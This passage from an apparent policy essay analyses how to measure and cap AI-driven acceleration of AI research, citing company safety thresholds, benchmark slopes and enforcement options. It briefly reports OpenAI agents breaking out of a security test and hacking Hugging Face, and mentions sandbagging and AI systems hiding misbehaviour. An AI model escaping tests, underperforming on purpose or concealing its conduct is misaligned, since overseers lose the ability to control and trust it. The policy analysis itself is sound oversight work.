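The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Any such acceleration might be short, though. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient makes the whole run 1.8x as efficient, but improving it further can't take the total past 2x.

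A speed cap does not depend on this threshold. If AI raised research effort by only 9% per point but models improved by many points, the laboratory could exceed a 2x speedup even though each round of acceleration was weaker than the last. A self-sustaining loop could also start from a small speedup, and the laboratory would then stay under the cap until the loop had run for some time.

### Checking the answer against benchmark scores

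An inspector can also check whether the models themselves are improving faster than before. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview. It calculated ECI scores for its own models, fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It used some internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

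The answer depended heavily on where the lines met. When they met at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86x. When they met at Opus 4.6, released the following February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28x. Mythos came out only two months after Opus 4.6, and over such a short period small changes have a large effect on the slope. For example, if two models are ten points apart, the slope is 60 points a year if they come out two months apart and 40 if they come out three months apart.

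Anthropic credited the jump to human research, mainly because of its interviews with the people behind the gains. Converting labour speedups into overall progress supports this view. Staff had reported a median speedup of 2x from both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With Greenblatt's e of 0.43, that would make overall progress about 1.35x as fast. Making progress 1.86x as fast would take a labour speedup of more than 4x, and making it 4.28x as fast would take about 30x. AI may have contributed, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the jump.

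The next model made Mythos look like an exception. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and the Opus 4.7 system card placed the model back on the earlier trend. On Epoch AI's scale, Opus 4.8 was only one point better than Opus 4.7. It scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out at least 13 months earlier. Anthropic's Opus models had therefore improved by at most about 15 points a year, which is no sign of acceleration.

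But an inspector who looked only at these public models would have missed Anthropic's best one. Anthropic had not released Mythos, which was already better than Opus 4.7. METR, which had access to internal data, later attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. Anthropic's explanation for the April jump could still be right, because METR covered a longer period and AI had improved since.

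Benchmark scores can also start rising faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning. An inspector who treated the ratio of the ECI slopes as a research speedup multiplier would have reported 1.9x. But when the AI Futures Project surveyed company researchers several months after these changes, most put the speedup from AI assistance at 1.3x or less.

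More compute, more staff or better data can steepen the line in the same way. A laboratory can also raise its score by training for the tests in the index.

The check is also slow. Suppose a laboratory would gain 15 points a year without AI and gains 30 with it. After three months, the difference is less than four points. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models of late 2025, was 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4, so that difference could easily be measurement error. After a year the difference would be 15 points and clear, but the laboratory would have been progressing twice as fast for the whole year. At the invented laboratory, where AI makes overall progress 1.08x as fast, the difference after a year would be only about one point, too small for any benchmark to confirm.

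Scores are most useful to an inspector as a check on the estimate from labour. If the slope of a laboratory's scores rises 1.86x but its labour speedup could account for only 1.35x, the inspector should ask for records of training compute, hiring and new methods before attributing the rest to AI. If those records show nothing unusual, the estimate of the labour speedup or of e is probably too low.

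## Setting the limit and applying it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a level of AI-driven research acceleration in their safety policies. A company that reaches its level has to add safeguards or review its risks, and OpenAI also promises to halt development until it has specified the safeguards. None of the three promises to keep its research below a certain speed, but their wording still shows anyone drafting such a limit which kinds of threshold are hard to apply.

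### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI causes a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. An earlier version described AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. The newer wording fits a speed cap better because it covers only AI's contribution. Under the earlier wording, a company could have reached the threshold by doubling its pace mainly through buying chips, while one whose researchers were running out of easy ideas could have missed it despite a twofold boost from AI.

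OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then has to tighten its security. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. OpenAI's example is making an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks.

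The speed test for the Critical level would be met late. Suppose software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months at the 2024 pace. At five times that pace, it would rise about tenfold in three months while OpenAI was still waiting to see whether the acceleration lasted. A laboratory could also run at four times its 2024 pace indefinitely without meeting this test.

The promised halt may also be short. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for computer security, where the framework prescribes the same halt. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and went ahead with the release. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that the company was rewriting the framework, so its thresholds may change.

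The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially". METR has pointed out that AI can greatly accelerate research before it can do all of it, so a threshold for full automation alone would not be enough.

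Vague thresholds lead to disputes when a clear answer matters most. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), experts then disagreed about whether OpenAI had crossed its Critical level for computer security. One thought that crossing it might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if this attack did not count, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

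The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly complains that OpenAI's self-improvement threshold doesn't define a superhuman research scientist clearly enough to distinguish one from today's AI, which is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. In the system card for its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI listed outside evaluators for biology and computer security but none for self-improvement. The post calls for independent bodies to decide when a company has crossed a threshold, because the company has a commercial interest in continuing.

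### What a 2x cap would permit

Software gains compound, so a small increase in the cap permits a lot more progress. The table assumes that people alone would double software efficiency every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues estimate that this is the recent pace, but it already includes some help from AI, so it is probably too fast for a baseline.

| Cap on software progress | Time to double efficiency | Growth in a year |
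|---|---|---|
| 1x (no speedup) | 4.5 months | 6.3x |
| 1.25x | 3.6 months | 10x |
| 1.5x | 3 months | 16x |
| 2x | 2.25 months | 40x |
| 3x | 1.5 months | 256x |
| 5x | 27 days | About 10,000x |

A 2x cap squares the yearly growth factor, and a 3x cap cubes it.

A cap on overall progress is looser than the table suggests. At the invented laboratory, software progress would have to triple before overall progress doubled, so a 2x cap on overall progress would allow software efficiency to rise 256-fold in a year. Holding software progress to 2x would require a separate cap. The overall cap would then rarely matter, except as a safeguard against AI speeding up progress in ways that the software figure doesn't include.

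The right cap depends on what the extra time is for. If new models would come out six months apart without AI speeding up research, and a safety team needs four months to study each one, the team can keep up only if the multiplier stays at or below 1.5x. A drafter could set the cap this way and raise it when safety teams show that they can work faster.

Measurement error limits how low the cap can go. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.3x to 3x, with a best guess of 2x, which is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With errors that large, an inspector could not reliably distinguish 1.2x from 1x. If a 1.2x cap applied whenever the upper end of the estimated range exceeded it, a laboratory whose true acceleration was 1.08x would trigger it about nine times in ten.

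The cap also has to take effect early enough. In the growth model from Chan and colleagues, full automation would double the pace of progress after about nine and a half months. If an inspector measured the doubling on the day it happened but the laboratory took three months to slow down, the pace would reach about 2.9 times its starting level. To stop the pace at 2x, the inspector would have to act at about 1.5x. With a six-month delay, he would have to act at about 1.2x, which he could not measure reliably. Shortening the delay may therefore help more than lowering the cap. These figures assume that AI does all the research and that compute doesn't limit it, so they describe one of the faster cases.

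### Acting on an uncertain estimate

The invented laboratory is well below the cap, with overall progress 1.08x as fast as it would be without AI. If all the errors in its records understated the speedup, the true figure would be about 1.35x. That figure assumes that AI makes coding ten times faster, that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that software progress responds as strongly as is plausible to faster work, and that only a third of progress comes from compute. If all the errors overstated the speedup, the true figure would be about 1.03x. An inspector could approve this laboratory without settling any of the disputes about how labour turns into progress.

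A rule has to specify whether the laboratory must act when the upper end of the estimated range, the best estimate, or the lower end reaches 2x. The table gives the chance that each version triggers action, assuming that nine in ten estimates fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true multiplier.

| True multiplier | Upper end reaches 2x | Best estimate reaches 2x | Lower end reaches 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
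| 1.2x | 33% | 2% | Under 1% |
| 1.5x | 68% | 12% | Under 1% |
| 2.5x | 99% | 82% | 23% |
| 3x | Nearly 100% | 95% | 50% |

If a regulator had to prove that the lower end of the estimated range was above 2x, it would miss a laboratory working at three times its normal pace half the time. If it only had to prove that the upper end was above 2x, it would wrongly flag a laboratory at 1.5x two thirds of the time.

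A missed violation and a false alarm do different kinds of harm. A laboratory at 3x that goes undetected for a quarter makes nine months' worth of progress when the cap allowed six, and then has a better model to help build the next. A laboratory at 1.5x that is wrongly made to stop using AI in research for a quarter loses six weeks' worth of progress. It can make that up later, but nobody can easily undo a capability that already exists. Frequent false alarms also do lasting damage, because laboratories and politicians will stop taking them seriously.

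A drafter could deal with this by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. When the upper end of the estimated range reaches 2x, the laboratory would have to let outsiders repeat the measurement within a month. Until they had done so, it could not bring new models into its research or give its agents more compute. This would do little harm to a laboratory whose true speedup is below 2x. When the best estimate reaches 2x, the laboratory would have to slow down, and it would face fines only if the lower end reached 2x.

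OpenAI has already acted on an upper bound. When it restricted work on Astra in August, it had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level for computer security. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for sandbagging (a model doing worse on tests than it could). If testers can't get a model to show its full ability, they should assume a cautious upper bound.

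Under such a rule, Anthropic would already have reached at least the first stage. METR's highest figure for Anthropic's acceleration was 3x, and if AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a 2.6x acceleration.

The companies' thresholds require a speedup to last, and a cap needs a similar condition for penalties, because one fast quarter could come from a lucky idea. Requiring two fast quarters in a row reduces the risk from random errors, but not from consistent ones. If the inspector overestimates the effect of labour on progress, the same error will be present in both quarters. The first two stages should not wait for a second quarter, since in the fast case above the pace would rise from 2x to 2.9x in that time.

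The rule should also specify when restrictions end. If they ended as soon as the best estimate fell to 1.99x, the laboratory would speed up again and be back over the cap at the next measurement. A regulator could keep the restrictions until the estimate had stayed below about 1.8x for two quarters.

### How a laboratory over the cap could slow down

Suppose the invented laboratory's AI later takes over most of the planning and analysis as well as the coding, and its labour speedup reaches 20x. With the same conversion as before, its software progress is about 3.3x as fast as it would be without AI, and its overall progress is 2.16x as fast. To bring overall progress back to 2x, the laboratory has to reduce its labour speedup to about 15.6x.

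The laboratory could cut the compute that its agents use. If the speedup grows with the square root of the number of agents, it would have to remove about 39% of them. But researchers will want to use the freed chips for experiments. If agents were using 15% of the laboratory's chips, the cut would leave room for about 7% more experiments. These could speed up software progress by about 4%, which would bring the speedup back up to 2.06x. The rule would have to require the laboratory to use the freed chips for something else, such as serving customers or safety work.

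Restrictions on a single model have the same weakness. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its researchers moved most of the compute to other models within days.

The laboratory could instead delay its own use of each new model. The only specific commitment of this kind is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which begins when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

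Häggström, who thinks that AI companies should stop altogether, finds the commitment almost worthless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

As Gould and Bostock found, waiting to use a new model in research does little to slow progress if the previous model is nearly as good. Suppose the invented laboratory trains a new model every six months, and its previous model gives a labour speedup of 15x, compared with 20x for the new one. Its overall progress is 1.98x as fast as without AI during the wait and 2.16x afterwards. A 14-day wait brings the average to about 2.14x and a 60-day wait to 2.10x. To average 2x, the laboratory would have to keep the new model out of its research for more than five months out of six.

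At that point the laboratory might as well never use the new model for AI research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, has suggested that the leading laboratory should not use its top model for frontier research. This rule is much easier to check than a multiplier, because an inspector only needs to know which model the researchers are using. It would also let rivals catch up if they could buy access to that model and use it in their own research. That would spread the benefits of the leader's work, but it would also speed up the rivals' research. The rule becomes weaker over time, since the laboratory's second-best model keeps improving too.

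The laboratory could require a person to approve every experiment its agents propose. If ten reviewers can each properly check four experiments a day, the laboratory can run about 800 in a month of 20 working days, however many the agents propose. This slows research and keeps people informed about it. But the agents could propose fewer, larger experiments, and tired reviewers may approve experiments without reading the proposals. An inspector should compare the time reviewers spend on each approval with the size of the experiment.

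Finally, the laboratory could slow its training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before customers can. At the invented laboratory, stopping all research for one month a year would reduce the multiplier from 2.16x to 1.98x. This method also stops progress that has nothing to do with AI assistance, but it has the advantage that a large training run is hard to hide.

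Some safeguards slow research as a side effect. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra compute. A laboratory that monitors its agents closely may therefore need fewer other restrictions to stay under a cap.

Governments could also prepare ways to slow a laboratory that refuses to slow down. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centre operators on procedures for pausing particular AI research jobs. The operators would need to know which jobs to pause, and that is much easier to arrange before an emergency than during one.

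### Keeping to the cap only on paper

The baseline, meaning the progress people would have made without AI, is the easiest number to dispute because nobody can observe it. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 24 points a year on a set of tests, and an inspector estimates that people alone would have achieved 12. The multiplier is 2x. If the laboratory persuades the inspector that its researchers are unusually good and would have achieved 15, the multiplier falls to 1.6x without any change in the research. A regulator should fix the method for estimating the baseline before each period begins, and apply any later correction only to future periods.

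Hiring also affects the baseline. If the baseline included planned hires, a laboratory could raise it by announcing a large recruitment drive and never completing it. The draft definition avoids this by assuming that the laboratory kept hiring at its earlier rate. But if a laboratory really did hire faster, its multiplier would rise as though AI had done the new researchers' work, so the inspector would have to estimate what the additional staff contributed and subtract it. Buying chips has the opposite effect, which a separate cap on software progress prevents.

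A laboratory could also get around the limit by moving work to another firm. The draft definition covers AI used by people at the laboratory, so a contractor could use AI to design new training methods and sell them to the laboratory. The rule should treat contractors, subsidiaries and companies under the same owner as part of the laboratory. Independent start-ups are more difficult, since a start-up may have made its discovery before the laboratory heard of it. If the laboratory bought the start-up, the inspector could count the resulting gain as AI-assisted progress unless the start-up's records showed that people had done the work. That might discourage laboratories from buying small companies, but this may be unavoidable in a rule for the largest developers.

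A laboratory could also get around the cap through timing. It might use AI to develop improvements for a year and train a new model only at the end. If progress is measured by the laboratory's best model, its multiplier would be zero for three quarters and very high in the fourth. Even if the rule averaged the four quarters, the laboratory's research would have reached a dangerous pace long before anyone acted. The inspector should use the laboratory's logs to count each improvement when an experiment confirms it, then check the total against the finished model.

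A laboratory could mislabel its capability research to avoid the limit. The draft definition exempts training data and grading from AI models if the laboratory already used them in established ways, so a laboratory has a reason to describe new methods as old ones. If safety research were exempt, a laboratory could also describe capability research as safety research.

### Safety research

A cap on progress needs no exemption for safety research, because it doesn't limit how much AI a laboratory uses. If agents spend a year looking for ways to detect deception in models and their findings make no model more capable, the multiplier does not change. If the findings do make models more capable, the draft definition counts the gain. Training with human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and made chatbots much more useful.

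If a laboratory slows down by limiting agents' compute or the use of new models, it also holds back its safety teams. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so its safety researchers can use a new model immediately. This seems right, since they need to study the model anyway. But the exemption makes it tempting to relabel capabilities work as safety work, and researchers may honestly disagree about what a project is for. A regulator could let safety teams use restricted models on a fixed share of compute, and require a later review of any result the laboratory wanted to use in training.

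An inspector should also check whether safety research is speeding up as much as other AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies track their progress in automating safety research separately from capabilities research, starting with model tests and staff surveys. They think safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

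### Competition between laboratories

If a cap applies to only one laboratory, that laboratory loses its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by six months' worth of progress at the normal pace. If it keeps to 2x while a rival runs at 3x, the rival catches up in six months. The leader must then either break the cap or let a laboratory with weaker safeguards take the lead.

Companies already feel this pressure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI complained that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. In June, according to Scientific American, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and said that all the leading laboratories would have to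 take part.

Slowing down does not always cost a company money. Gupta reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. This is weak evidence, because many other things can move a share price and investors may have thought the measures too small to matter.

China is the harder problem for an American law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and an end to remote access to data centres from China. He argues that these would protect the American lead and let companies develop their models more carefully. Under this plan, how much American laboratories can slow down depends on the length of their lead. President Trump has cited the same competition with China to argue for lighter rules.

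A cap could apply only to laboratories near the frontier, because a laboratory well behind can catch up quickly by copying published methods, which is less dangerous than advancing the frontier. Chan and colleagues would likewise reserve the strictest reporting and auditing for companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above some meaningful threshold. The exemption would have to end before a follower caught up, or the fastest laboratory could be one that the cap didn't cover.

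### Who would do the measuring

Laboratories hold nearly all the evidence, so an inspector depends on what they are required to report. Chan and colleagues want standard reports to governments and outside auditors. These would cover how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how spending is split among people, experiments and AI assistants. They would also cover how a company decides to expand its internal use of a model. An inspector could calculate much of the multiplier from such reports, but would still need researchers' time records and a way to check that the reports were true.

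Companies will want to keep these figures from competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. To enforce a cap on individual laboratories, a regulator would need each one's figures, but it could publish only the estimated range for each laboratory and whether that laboratory had kept to the cap. Outsiders can use public sources to check a few things, such as staff numbers and the division of compute.

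Inspectors could also work inside the laboratories. Chan and colleagues compare this to American nuclear and bank supervision, in which the regulator places inspectors at the sites it oversees. These inspectors could see an unreleased model the day researchers began using it and ask them what they thought of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require laboratories to give evaluators the kind of access employees have, and says Anthropic has begun to work with some evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, recommends similar steps, but it is voluntary.

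A laboratory may redact the evidence of evaluators embedded in it, as Anthropic did with METR's. Under a speed cap, these evaluators should therefore be able to report their full evidence to the regulator, even if the public sees only part of it. The regulator should also choose and pay them, since a company that chose its own evaluators could replace those who gave high estimates.

Existing laws require much less than this. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Chan and colleagues examine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which figures to report. A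 company could therefore comply without telling anyone how much faster its research had become.

A speed cap would need a new law, or at least new rules under an existing one. The law or rules would have to define the multiplier, require the records, give inspectors access and name someone who could order a laboratory to slow down. Most of these provisions are useful even without a cap. A government unsure about limiting speed could start by requiring the measurements, and would then have several quarters of figures to use if it later set a limit.

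### The published proposals

Several people and organisations have proposed ways to slow or limit AI development. The table sets out what each would limit.

| Proposal | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | How much capabilities may increase in a given period, as one possible condition for continuing |
| Amodei | Use of a new model to build its successors for 60 to 90 days; training or use of models whose safeguards lag behind |
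| OpenAI, November 2026 | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | Compute in training runs, and research into better algorithms |
| Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders | Superintelligent AI, which they would ban |

None of these proposals would cap a research speedup multiplier.

The limit that Chan and colleagues mention comes closest to limiting how much AI speeds up AI research, although it would also count gains made without AI. They do not suggest a number, a period or a measure of capability for it.

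Amodei calls his waiting period a speed limit, but it restricts when a laboratory may use a model, not how fast research may go with the models it already has. His proposal to tie progress to safeguards could have a larger effect. Governments or approved auditors would test models, and could block training or use if capabilities had passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. A laboratory could then go as fast as its safeguards allowed. This directly addresses the worry behind a speed cap, but it requires measuring safeguards, which may be harder than measuring speed.

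OpenAI's November proposal would limit the level of capability. The company wants to base the limit mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a laboratory would have to show that people could still monitor its models reliably. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from the company's internal code. A speed cap that used perplexity to measure progress would have the same problems.

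An earlier OpenAI proposal would help a speed cap more. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI called for international standards, including shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that could trigger an immediate review. Each government would decide whether to make the standards law, and OpenAI did not intend them as a licensing system. If laboratories agreed on how to measure the speedup, a government could add a limit later without reopening the argument about definitions.

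Some critics think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, who told Amodei that laws are better than blog posts and that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. Such a ban would not need a multiplier, but it would need a definition of AI too powerful to control and a way to recognise it before a laboratory builds it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

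An agreement between countries would need its own inspectors. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing tools to verify such agreements in advance, and cite *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, as an example of work on this. Countries might accept limits on training compute more readily than a speed cap. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but to estimate how much AI speeds up research, they would have to examine how another country's researchers spend their time.
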